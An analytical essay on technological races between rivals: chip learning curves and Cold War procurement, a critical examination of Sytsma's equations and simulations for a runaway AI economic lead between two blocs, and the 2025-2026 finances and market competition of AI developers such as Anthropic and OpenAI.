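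Early orders made chips cheaper through learning by doing. Each time the total number of semiconductor devices ever made doubled, the cost of making one fell by 20 to 30%. If $c_0$ is the starting cost, $d$ the fall per doubling and $n$ the number of doublings, the new cost is

$$c_n=c_0(1-d)^n$$

After output doubles five times, to 32 times the original level, the cost is between a third and a sixth of what it was. Lower prices attracted makers of business computers and industrial equipment, whose orders raised output and cut costs again, and at that point the cycle no longer depended on the arms race.

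How the American government bought chips mattered as well as how much it bought. The armed forces gave contracts to new firms, while European defence ministries mostly used their established suppliers. The American forces also required each chip maker to share its design and methods with a second American producer, so that one company's problems could not delay a missile, and this spread knowledge among competing firms. Like the European rulers who copied one another's guns, American chip makers found it hard to keep a lead over one another, but together they moved ahead of foreign producers.

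A commercial market for chips would probably have appeared without Minuteman and Apollo, but later. The military paid for little of Kilby's research, and Texas Instruments saw from the beginning that chips could have civilian uses. An early start was not enough for success, since Britain's Ferranti was also making chips for the Royal Navy by 1961. Mowery emphasises the size of American purchases and the competition among new firms.

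The lead wasn't permanent either. By 1987 American chip makers were worried enough about Japanese competition to set up a joint research group, and the government paid half the cost. Military chips often lagged behind commercial ones by the 1970s, so the military was now learning from commercial chip makers instead of the other way around. A government programme to close that gap took ten years, cost nearly $900 million instead of about $200 million, and failed to meet its goals.

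### Mistaken beliefs and lasting leads

A government can have good reason to spend money against a threat that probably doesn't exist. Suppose that preparing costs $C$, that being unprepared for a real threat would cost $L$, and that the threat is real with probability $p$. Preparing is worthwhile if

$$pL>C$$

If $L$ is twenty times $C$, a probability above 5% is enough to justify preparing. McNamara (1967) defended this kind of caution in the speech *Mutual Deterrence*, saying that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case". But the calculation is incomplete because it treats the rival's plans as fixed. If preparing makes the rival build more weapons, the true cost is higher than $C$.

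Better information did not reliably bring spending back down. The Manhattan Project continued after the fear of a German bomb had passed, as did the Minuteman programme after the fear of a missile gap. By then, each project had factories, supporters and a new reason to continue.

Fear of a rival could persuade a government to pay for a technological lead, but keeping that lead depended on other things. Britain kept its lead in battleships because it could raise taxes more easily than Germany and didn't also need a large army. The United States lost its nuclear monopoly because the Soviet Union could copy the bomb and was willing to pay for it. The larger American arsenal then lost much of its value as Soviet retaliation became more dangerous. American chipmakers had customers who wanted chips for their own reasons, and their purchases paid for further improvements even when fear of a rival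 wasn't driving the government to buy.

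## When a lead grows and when it shrinks

The American lead in chips grew while sales were paying for improvements, and shrank when Japanese makers caught up. Some forces widen any lead and others narrow it, and the lead grows if the widening forces are stronger. Sytsma's model of decisive economic advantage gives exact conditions for a lead to grow. The model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, in a future where AI can do any job a person can.

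### The gaps in the model

The model describes only the differences between the two blocs. The technology gap, $\Delta x$, is how much better the leader's AI and other methods of production are. The deployment gap, $\Delta z$, is how much more labour the leader's economy gets from AI. The hardware gap, $\Delta h$, is the difference in the chips, data centres and power supplies that AI runs on, and the income gap, $\Delta y$, is the difference in income per person.

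All four are differences between natural logarithms. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Halving a gap of 4.6 therefore turns a hundredfold lead into a tenfold one.

A bloc's deployment is $z=\ln(1+\eta a)$, where $a$ is the number of AI workers per person and $\eta$ is how productive each one is compared with a person. If each person had one AI worker four times as productive as a human, the economy would have five times as much effective labour as without AI.

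The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which outside advantages push the gaps up. After these have faded, the gaps change according to three equations, in which a dot means the rate of change per year:

$$\Delta\dot{x}=\lambda_x\Delta x+\beta\min(\Delta z,\Delta h)$$

$$\Delta\dot{z}=\rho\Delta x+\lambda_z\Delta z-\tau\max(\Delta z-\Delta h,\,0)$$

$$\Delta\dot{h}=\mu\Delta y+\lambda_h\Delta h$$

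| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_x$ | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if copying closes the gap, positive if better AI helps the leader to improve AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| $\lambda_z$ | Speed at which the follower catches up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| $\lambda_h$ | Speed at which the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
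| $\beta$ | Learning by doing: how much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| $\rho$ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| $\tau$ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| $\mu$ | How much extra income adds to the hardware gap | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A $\lambda$ of −0.15 means that a gap would halve in 4.6 years if nothing else affected it.

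Hardware "binds" when the leader's advantage in deployment would otherwise be larger than its advantage in hardware. The leader then can't run all the AI it wants to use, and it learns only from the AI it runs. The model includes only the gaps between the blocs, so for a given hardware gap its results are the same whether chips are scarce or both blocs have plenty.

Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines:

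$$\Delta y=\alpha\Delta\kappa+(1-\alpha)(\Delta x+\Delta z)$$

Here $\Delta\kappa$ is the gap in capital per person and $\alpha$, capital's share of income, is 0.3. If investors respond quickly to the leader's higher productivity, capital rises in proportion and the income gap is $\Delta x+\Delta z$. If they respond slowly, part of that gap appears later. For example, if $\Delta x+\Delta z$ is 0.5, the leader is 65% richer at once when investors respond quickly. When they respond slowly, it is 42% richer at first and takes about ten years to cover half the remaining distance to 65%, assuming capital wears out at 10% a year.

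### Three ways for the gap to keep growing

The simplest way is for $\lambda_x$ to be positive, so that technology feeds itself. If nothing else affected the technology gap, it would follow

$$\Delta x(t)=\Delta x(0)\,e^{\lambda_x t}$$

Suppose that $\lambda_x$ is 0.1 and the leader's technology is 1.2 times as good as the follower's. After 20 years it is 3.8 times as good, and after 30 years it is 39 times as good. The lead grows by a larger percentage every year, a kind of superexponential growth, because the logarithm of the ratio between the two technologies grows exponentially. The only other term in the technology equation, learning by doing, can't stop this growth because it also favours the leader.

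If copying makes $\lambda_x$ negative, the gap can still grow when deployment and learning feed each other. To find out when this happens, suppose that hardware is plentiful and the deployment gap stays constant for a while. The technology gap settles where learning exactly offsets copying:

$$\Delta x=-\frac{\beta}{\lambda_x}\Delta z$$

Putting this into the deployment equation gives

$$\Delta\dot{z}=\left(\lambda_z-\frac{\beta\rho}{\lambda_x}\right)\Delta z$$

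The bracket is positive, and the gap grows, if

$$\beta\rho>\lambda_x\lambda_z$$

Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. The left side measures how strongly learning and deployment reinforce each other, and the right side measures how quickly the follower catches up in both. Holding one gap constant is a shortcut, but it gives the exact threshold because neither gap is changing there.

When hardware binds, a deployment advantage is worth only as much as the hardware advantage behind it. The income gap becomes $\Delta x+\Delta h$ if capital adjusts quickly, and the technology gap settles at $-(\beta/\lambda_x)\Delta h$. The hardware equation is then

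$$\Delta\dot{h}=\left(\lambda_h+\mu-\frac{\beta\mu}{\lambda_x}\right)\Delta h$$

and the gap grows if

$$\beta\mu>\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$$

In the reinvestment loop, income buys hardware, more hardware allows more use of AI, and more use improves the technology and raises income. A shortage of hardware slows the leader, but it also keeps out a follower that can't afford to buy more. Slow investment in ordinary capital delays the divergence but doesn't change either threshold.

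### A lead that depends on hardware

One of Sytsma's illustrations, the "stable gap", represents a lead that lasts for decades without becoming a runaway lead. In it, all three $\lambda$s are −0.15, $\beta$ is 0.2, $\rho$ is 0.4 and $\mu$ is 0.05, and hardware is the binding constraint.

With unlimited hardware, these same numbers would produce a runaway lead. The feedback between learning and deployment, $\beta\rho$, is 0.08, more than three times $\lambda_x\lambda_z$, which is 0.0225. When the two $\lambda$s are equal, the gap's long-run growth rate is

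$$\lambda+\sqrt{\beta\rho}=-0.15+0.283=0.133$$

so the gap grows by about 13% a year and doubles every five years.

With hardware binding, $\beta\mu$ is 0.010 and $\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$ is 0.015, so the gap shrinks. Its long-run rate of change, $s$, is the larger solution of

$$(s-\lambda_x)(s-\lambda_h-\mu)=\beta\mu$$

which is −0.022. The gap therefore takes about 32 years to halve, much longer than the 4.6 years it would take without the feedback.

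The amount of reinvestment that would make the gap grow again comes from setting the two sides of the condition equal:

$$0.2\mu=-0.15(-0.15+\mu)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\mu=0.064$$

In the table, the leader starts with an advantage of 0.25 in technology, deployment and hardware, which makes it about 1.65 times as rich as the follower. Capital adjusts quickly.

| Conditions | Leader's income as a multiple of the follower's after 10 years | After 20 years |
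|---|---|---|
| Unlimited hardware | 7.0 | About 1,500 |
| Hardware binds, $\mu=0.05$ | 1.55 | 1.43 |
| Hardware binds, $\mu=0.10$ | 2.3 | 3.9 |

The figure of 1,500 is so large because doubling a logarithmic gap squares the ratio. A tenfold lead becomes a hundredfold lead after one doubling and a ten-thousandfold lead after the next. Even a fairly modest growth rate can therefore have a large effect. A leader that starts 1.65 times as rich would be a hundred times as rich within 20 years if the logarithmic gap grew by just over 11% a year.

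But in this example, hardware would soon limit a lead that began with the development flywheel, and the lead would then depend on reinvestment. The leader's hardware advantage could keep up with its deployment advantage only if $\mu$ were at least 0.166, and the simulations use values up to 0.1.

Sytsma reports that changing the key parameters of each illustration by 20% almost never changed the kind of outcome over 20 years. The stable gap, however, is close to the point where it would start to grow. If learning by doing and reinvestment were both 20% stronger, the gap would grow instead of shrinking, though it would take almost two centuries to double.

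### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the first table. The runs covered four lengths of head start, each with fast and slow investment. An outcome counted as extreme if the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which requires it to outgrow the follower by about 26% a year.

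The gap eventually closed in about 21% of runs. In 51%, the leader became a hundred times as rich. In the remaining 28%, the gap was growing but still far from that level, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 1.3 times as rich.

A longer head start had almost no effect on how often the gap closed, because the thresholds in the equations don't depend on starting values. It did bring the hundredfold mark closer. Lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs that reached the mark from 46% to 62% with fast investment, and from 39% to 58% with slow investment.

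Technology fed itself in 1,942 (96%) of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the others, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware and 2 on the development flywheel. In Sytsma's shorter essay, the median time to reach that gap is about 10 years when technology feeds itself, with some cases taking only three years, and about 14.5 years when it doesn't.

### Why the shares aren't probabilities

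Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Any value above zero makes the gap grow, and 62.5% of that range is above zero, so most of the divergence comes from the choice of range. With a range of −0.50 to 0.30, only 37.5% of runs would have had self-feeding technology.

Whether a run reached a hundredfold gap depended strongly on the sign of $\lambda_x$. If the draws were even, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive value, and 1,942 of those (about 78%) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%). Someone who accepted the rest of the model but thought there was a 10% chance that technology feeds itself (a positive $\lambda_x$) would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%. If they thought that chance was 50%, the figure would be about 42%.

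The study uses wide ranges to find patterns that hold under many assumptions, and is explicitly not a forecast. But in the essay, Sytsma cites the 40 to 60% of runs that reached the hundredfold mark as a sign that such outcomes "do not require exceptional assumptions". Those percentages can't support this claim, because people disagree about whether self-feeding technology is itself an exceptional assumption.

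The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. It assumes that automated AI research makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives copying. Software progress without automation is about 1.4 a year in logarithms, which gives

$$0.25\times0.5\times(4-1)\times1.4\approx0.53$$

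This is the total amount by which the gap would grow each year, whereas $\lambda_x$ is growth per unit of existing gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Using the number as $\lambda_x$ makes the leader's advantage too small when it is barely ahead and far too large when it is far ahead. It also makes the advantage permanent, although a fixed yearly advantage would disappear once the follower automated its own research.

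The range for reinvestment may be wrong in the opposite direction. Sytsma matches $\mu$ to the share of gross domestic product (GDP) that goes into AI infrastructure, from 0.3% for recent spending to 10% for something like a wartime mobilisation. But if both blocs invest the same share of their income, that share cancels out of the gap between them. The model's equation for ordinary capital handles this correctly:

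$$\Delta\dot{\kappa}=\delta(\Delta y-\Delta\kappa)$$

Here $\delta$ is the rate at which capital wears out. If hardware worked the same way and wore out at 15% a year, $\mu$ would be 0.15 rather than 0.10 or less, and the "stable gap" would grow by about 11% a year. The simulations may therefore overstate how often technology feeds itself and understate how often reinvestment is enough on its own.

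Recent data don't settle the sign of $\lambda_x$. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged American ones by 7 months on average, and the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. If the lag is roughly steady, the forces widening and narrowing it roughly cancel out. $\lambda_x$ could still be negative, with learning by doing and other American advantages offsetting it.

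Measures from late 2026 differ on whether the American lead over China in AI was shrinking or growing. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at a record low of about 3% in October. In December, *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"; 祁, 2026) noted that the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index where the leading American one scored 65, although the index had recently switched to harder tests. None of these figures measures how widely each economy uses AI, which matters just as much in the theoretical model.

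### Trying to stop the leader late

Sytsma also took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and tested two policies the follower could have adopted when the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" combines restrictions on advanced chips with other measures to slow the leader's research and data-centre construction. "Ecosystem containment" is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

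The table shows the percentage of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

| Policy | Strength | Technology feeds itself | Technology doesn't feed itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

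When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if existing technology sped up further development and 6.9 years if it didn't.

The low success rate against self-feeding technology is largely due to how Sytsma defined the policy. Strong denial multiplies $\beta$ and $\mu$ by 0.7 but lowers $\lambda_x$ by only 0.06. Since 88% of the positive values in the range are above 0.06, technology would still feed itself in most of these runs. The simulations don't show whether a policy that reduced research more would work, or whether any government could carry one out. The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs.

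It's also unclear how a follower would impose such a policy. A country can deny chips to its rival only if it or its allies control the supply. The best-known restrictions of this kind, American export controls, come from the country that is ahead.

The study concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The evidence supports this well for self-feeding technology, where strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it began early. Without self-feeding technology, the evidence is mixed. Strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, and at the fivefold mark it succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

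The equations also have no point of no return. A policy that brings the feedback below the threshold will eventually close any gap, whether the leader is twice or fifty times as rich. Late policies fail partly because the leader is already close to the hundredfold mark. The model leaves out a better reason for a real follower to act early, which is that matching the leader's spending takes a larger share of the follower's income as the gap widens. If the leader spends 5% of its income on AI hardware, a follower with the same population and half the income per person can match it by spending 10%. At a fifth of the income per person it would need to spend 25%, and at a hundredth it would need to spend five times its entire income.

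### Catching up from further behind

The equations are linear, so a follower closes the same percentage of the gap each year however far behind it is. Sytsma describes this as an approximation and accepts that a follower with more to copy may close a larger percentage. In that case, according to the study, a gap that grows without limit in the linear model would usually level off at a very large but finite size.

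How large depends on a number that nobody has measured. Suppose, for example, that

$$\Delta\dot{x}=(0.10-c\,\Delta x)\Delta x$$

where $c$ is how much easier catching up becomes as the gap grows. The gap stops growing at $0.10/c$. If $c$ is 0.02, the leader's technology ends up 148 times as good as the follower's. If $c$ is 0.05, it ends up 7.4 times as good, which is a big lead but not an insurmountable one.

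Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries developing advanced AI and assumes much faster copying than Sytsma does. The follower starts six months behind, and copying closes about 10.6% of the gap each month, which would halve it in six and a half months if nothing else affected it. In Sytsma's simulations, even the fastest copying would take more than two years to halve the gap. The models measure capability on different scales, and Gan chose this rate to fit a scenario rather than estimating it from data. Still, Gan and Sytsma make very different assumptions about the speed of copying, which is one of the most important numbers in the problem.

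### When AI can't fully replace people

The main model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. Sytsma replies in an appendix that relaxing this would not necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage. The appendix uses a standard measure, $\sigma$, of how easily AI can replace people. A 1% increase in the amount of AI labour raises effective labour by

$$\frac{(\eta a)^{\epsilon}}{1+(\eta a)^{\epsilon}}\ \text{per cent,}\qquad \epsilon=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

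Suppose an economy has nine times as much AI labour as human labour, so $\eta a$ is 9. If $\sigma$ is 2, a 1% increase in AI labour raises effective labour by 0.75%. As AI becomes more common, this figure rises towards 1%, so imperfect substitution matters less.

That holds only when $\sigma$ is above 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the same increase raises effective labour by just 0.1%, and the effect shrinks towards zero as AI spreads. People become the bottleneck, so a leader with far more AI than its rival gains little. AI with this limitation would not be AGI in the usual sense, so the objection applies mainly to the years before AI can do everything. The follower could use those years to catch up.

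### Allies and changes of strategy

The model has only two blocs and compares their income per person. An alliance mostly changes a bloc's total resources, so the model can't represent one of the most common ways of resisting a leader. Total resources also depend on population. A follower with four times the leader's population and a hundredth of its income per person would have a twenty-fifth of its total income. Sytsma acknowledges that the model omits allies and third countries, and says that the results describe the structure of the competition rather than predict its outcome.

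The blocs also don't change their behaviour as the competition goes on, unlike the parties in a contest model. Each side reacts to the gap in the same way for 20 years, and when the follower does adopt a new policy, the leader doesn't respond. The model therefore contains a reinvestment loop but no rivalry loop. Sytsma defends the fixed parameters and savings rates as simplifications that make it easier to see which feedback causes a gap to grow.

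*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China as choosing their strategies. In the simplest version, a prisoner's dilemma, both countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each sabotages the other. A leader that expected sabotage might spend some of its income on protecting its data centres instead of building more, which would weaken the reinvestment loop.

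One other simplification probably makes the loop too weak. In the model, more hardware improves the leader's technology only by letting it use more AI and learn from the experience. AI developers also use chips directly, to run experiments and train new models. Sytsma left this link out because its effect is hard to separate from the others. If $\gamma$ is the strength of the direct effect, the condition for a growing gap when hardware binds becomes

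$$(\beta+\gamma)\mu>\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$$

In the "stable gap" case, the leader would pull away if $\gamma$ were even slightly above 0.1, which is half the strength of learning by doing.

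## How AI companies and states turn money into stronger AI

An AI developer collects money from customers and investors and spends most of it on computing power and staff. It uses some of the computing power to serve customers and the rest to develop its next model. Company accounts show where the money came from and who received it, but they don't measure how much better the next model is.

Anthropic is the best-documented case because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. In 2025 it had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure (Kanchwala, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*). Its revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, when it made its first operating profit (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly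 strong*). Revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

In 2025, Anthropic spent about $1.60 on compute for every dollar of revenue, so investors had to cover part of the bill. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute, or about 59 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. By then, revenue from customers covered the whole compute bill.

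OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from leaks. Cape Fear Advisors' commentary *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Landymore (2026) reports its latest quarterly operating loss in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

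| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Compute used for research, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Annualised revenue, autumn 2026 | $68 billion (third quarter times four) | About $50 billion |
| Operating loss, latest quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Money available, autumn 2026 | $146.6 billion, including a credit line | $130 billion |

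Research compute alone was equal to 64% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025 and 89% of Anthropic's, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), which uses figures Epoch AI collected from company statements and press reports. Each company spent more than ten times as much on research compute as the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models it released that year. The rest presumably went on experiments and unreleased models.

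### Money earned and money raised

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's business for the first time brought in more cash than it used. The surplus was $3.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's share sale in November raised about $81 billion, more than twenty times as much. On 17 November, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still described a smaller sale of up to $64 billion, or about $74 billion if the banks handling it used their option to buy extra shares. Existing shareholders were to sell less than 3% of the shares, so nearly all of the money would go to the company.

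Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But it has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reports that a draft prospectus from September had put the company's compute commitments at $518 billion, most of which it could not cancel. Williams calculates that Anthropic's annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending.

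Investors will also fund a company that is behind. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $87 million in January 2024, when OpenAI's was more than twenty times as large. By late May 2026, Anthropic's had passed $47 billion, and the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's $852 billion. OpenAI's early income was not enough to keep it ahead.

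OpenAI is now trying to catch up. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, so $130 billion would last almost three years at that rate. But raising more has become harder. Forlini reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering both the amount and its target valuation. In the contest models, a follower spends less when it thinks it will lose. OpenAI's investors may reach that conclusion before OpenAI does, but it has enough money to keep spending without their support for a while.

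### Who else gets the money

Much of the spending on compute becomes profit for chip makers. Nvidia, the largest of them, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. Nvidia can spend this profit on designing better chips, but it will sell those chips to the leader's rivals too, so the money helps speed up AI in general but does little for the lead of the company that paid it.

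Developers can also bid up the price of compute when they all want more at once. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the price had historically fallen by around 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Anthropic blamed expensive short-term compute for turning its second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. (That isn't the whole explanation, because the third quarter also included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, which didn't involve any cash.)

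Some of the money goes to direct competitors. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users. Anthropic has also promised to buy compute from Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI. Close to half of OpenAI's spending in 2025 went to Microsoft.

Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, a fairly small loss given that revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. AI developers lose far more when customers move to a newer model.

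### How quickly a model loses its value

A trained model doesn't wear out, so it can lose value only if customers start to prefer something else. Zhang and colleagues measured how fast this happens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from almost every major company. They combined its weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 with prices and test results from Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests AI models. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers.

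The study measured each version's share of the marketplace's revenue four weeks after launch and tracked it for a year. The median version near the frontier lost half of its initial share within 12 weeks and three quarters within 20. After a year, it had about 4% of its initial share left. Developers usually kept serving a version for 16 months, long after most customers had moved on.

Income fell much less, because the market was growing. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start. If OpenRouter's revenue had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the fall would have been 67 to 78%.

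To find out who took the lost share, the study assumed that models more than 26 weeks old kept a constant appeal, and measured other models' gains and losses against them. It could not compare months with and without a rival release because almost every month had one. On this basis, newer models from rivals took 84% of the lost share and the developer's own newer models took 14%. The rivals' part ranges from 76 to 90% with age cutoffs between 12 and 45 weeks, but falls to about half with a cutoff of 52 weeks. If customers who switch models prefer to stay with the same developer, its own newer models account for about a third of the lost share.

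The price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year, almost entirely because developers released new models that offered more for the money. They seldom cut the prices of existing models.

### What happens to a developer that stops

Zhang and colleagues also estimate how fast a developer would lose its position if it stopped releasing models while its rivals continued. Let $s$ be its market share, $g$ the speed at which rivals improve and $\theta$ how strongly customers respond to capability. The share then shrinks at the rate

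$$-\frac{d\ln s}{dt}=\theta(1-s)g$$

They measure capability on a scale built from many tests, where one unit is the standard deviation across models on sale. The estimate of $\theta$ is 2.74, which means that a model one unit better than another gets about fifteen times the share at the same price and with other features equal. The frontier advances by 1.03 units a year, and a typical leading developer has 27% of the market. This gives

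$$2.74\times0.73\times1.03\approx2.06$$

The study's own figure is 2.07, presumably because its inputs were less rounded. At that rate, a developer would lose half its share in four months and 87% in a year.

This is a calculation from customers' observed choices, because no leading developer stopped releasing models during the period. The formula works reasonably well for individual models. Across twelve uses, such as programming and legal work, measured rates of decline averaged 0.96 times the predicted rates. It fails badly for translation, where older models didn't lose share at all. In programming, which is half of the marketplace's classified traffic, older models lost half their share in nine weeks.

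OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing a single line of text. Large companies with negotiated contracts aren't in the data and probably switch more slowly, so the 87% figure is best read as the loss among customers who can switch easily.

A model that sells for such a short time has to sell well immediately. With a 60% profit margin, it needs annualised revenue of about three times its development cost within a month of launch. A $1 billion training run would thus require roughly $3 billion a year in sales. A model that misses this target may still be worth developing, because data, methods and other research carry over into the next one.

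### Whether the companies invest too much

A company that improves its model takes profit from rivals, which gives it a reason to invest more than would be best for everyone together. It also gives customers benefits beyond what they pay for, which it ignores, and this makes it invest less. Zhang and colleagues compare the two effects. If companies set their prices to maximise profit, the ratio of the first to the second is

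$$\frac{1-s_0-s}{1-s}=\frac{1-0.19-0.27}{1-0.27}=0.74$$

Here $s_0$ is the share of everything outside the main paid models, such as free versions and small models. The profit taken from rivals is about three quarters of the extra benefit to customers, so the race brings too little investment. This ratio stayed below one under several other estimates of how customers respond to prices, with profit margins of 40 to 80%. A small improvement is worth 17% more to society as a whole than to the company making it.

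This comparison leaves out how rivals would react, so the study also simulated two companies that each decide every month whether to release a new model. When a release costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, each company releases four models a year. Each would release three if the two agreed to maximise their combined profit, and at least six if they also cared about customers. As in Loury's result, the companies race harder than is best for them as a group, but they release too few models once customers' gains are counted.

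The calculation includes only the companies' profits and costs and their customers' benefits. If each improvement also raised the risk of accidents or misuse, and the harm to other people were greater than about a quarter of the extra benefit to customers, the same equation would imply that the companies invest too much. The study is good evidence about whether the companies waste money taking one another's customers, but not about whether they should develop AI faster.

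### Whether early leads have grown

No company stayed at the top of the independent rankings throughout 2025 and 2026. In the second half of 2025, xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each held first place on Artificial Analysis's index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in late October 2026. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Google's newest model.

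These changes in which company leads are weaker evidence against growing leads than they seem, because companies that release models at different times will keep overtaking one another. In the simulation, two equal companies swap the lead eight times a year when a release costs 0.6% of annual revenue.

A better test is whether gaps in capability widen over time. Zhang and colleagues compared the best model of each of 22 developers with the average of the top five. A developer's distance from that average was typically 1.05 times as large six months later, plus or minus about 0.14. The gaps therefore stayed roughly constant, and the estimate is too imprecise to show whether these companies are above RAND's threshold for a growing lead.

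Leads gained from a single release did shrink. In the month of a major release, the developer gained an average of 0.51 units relative to the top five, but 0.33 remained after six months and 0.20 after a year. These findings are compatible because a new model puts its developer further ahead than usual for a while, then the developer gradually returns towards its normal position.

Market shares have been more stable. On OpenRouter, Anthropic had the highest revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, but its share moved between one third and two thirds without settling at the top of that range. It kept its place by releasing models often, and its typical frontier release came one week after a rival's. By a standard measure, the marketplace in early 2026 was about as concentrated as one with three companies of equal size. The main paid models also gained at the expense of free and minor ones, whose share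 fell from 27% before May 2025 to 15% afterwards.

In the wider market, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI had far more revenue in 2025, but Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. From these rates, Epoch AI projected in early 2026 that Anthropic would pass OpenAI around the middle of the year, and Anthropic was clearly ahead by the third quarter. If a lead in compute matters, Anthropic may stay ahead, because its spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

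Revenue growth at the leading companies also seemed to be speeding up. Todd puts it at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This looks like superexponential growth, but the same pattern can also appear when faster-growing companies come to make up more of the total. For example, one company might earn 10 and grow 3.4-fold a year while another earns 1 and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue would grow 4.0-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.5-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stayed the same.

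Todd said the test would be whether Anthropic kept up its pace after catching OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, equivalent to about 4.6-fold a year. OpenAI's revenue barely changed in October and November. Compute was scarce, so a temporary shortage of supply, rather than weak demand, may have held revenue back, but so far the figures don't show a reinvestment loop that keeps getting faster.

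New competitors can also still enter the race if they have enough money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power in May 2026 was equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that most of it was being used outside the leading AI labs. In December Amazon released a new model, Ergo, which early users liked.

### Public money and the race

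Governments often say they are in a race, but they have spent much less on it than companies have. The White House's July 2025 AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, mostly concerned looser rules, faster permits for data centres and exports of American technology. In January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a planned $500 billion data-centre project, but the money was to come from OpenAI, SoftBank and other investors.

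Congress approved $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories in 2022. Supporters argued that America had to compete with China, but they also pointed to chip shortages that had stopped car plants during the pandemic. It is hard to say how much of the money Congress would have approved because of the shortages alone.

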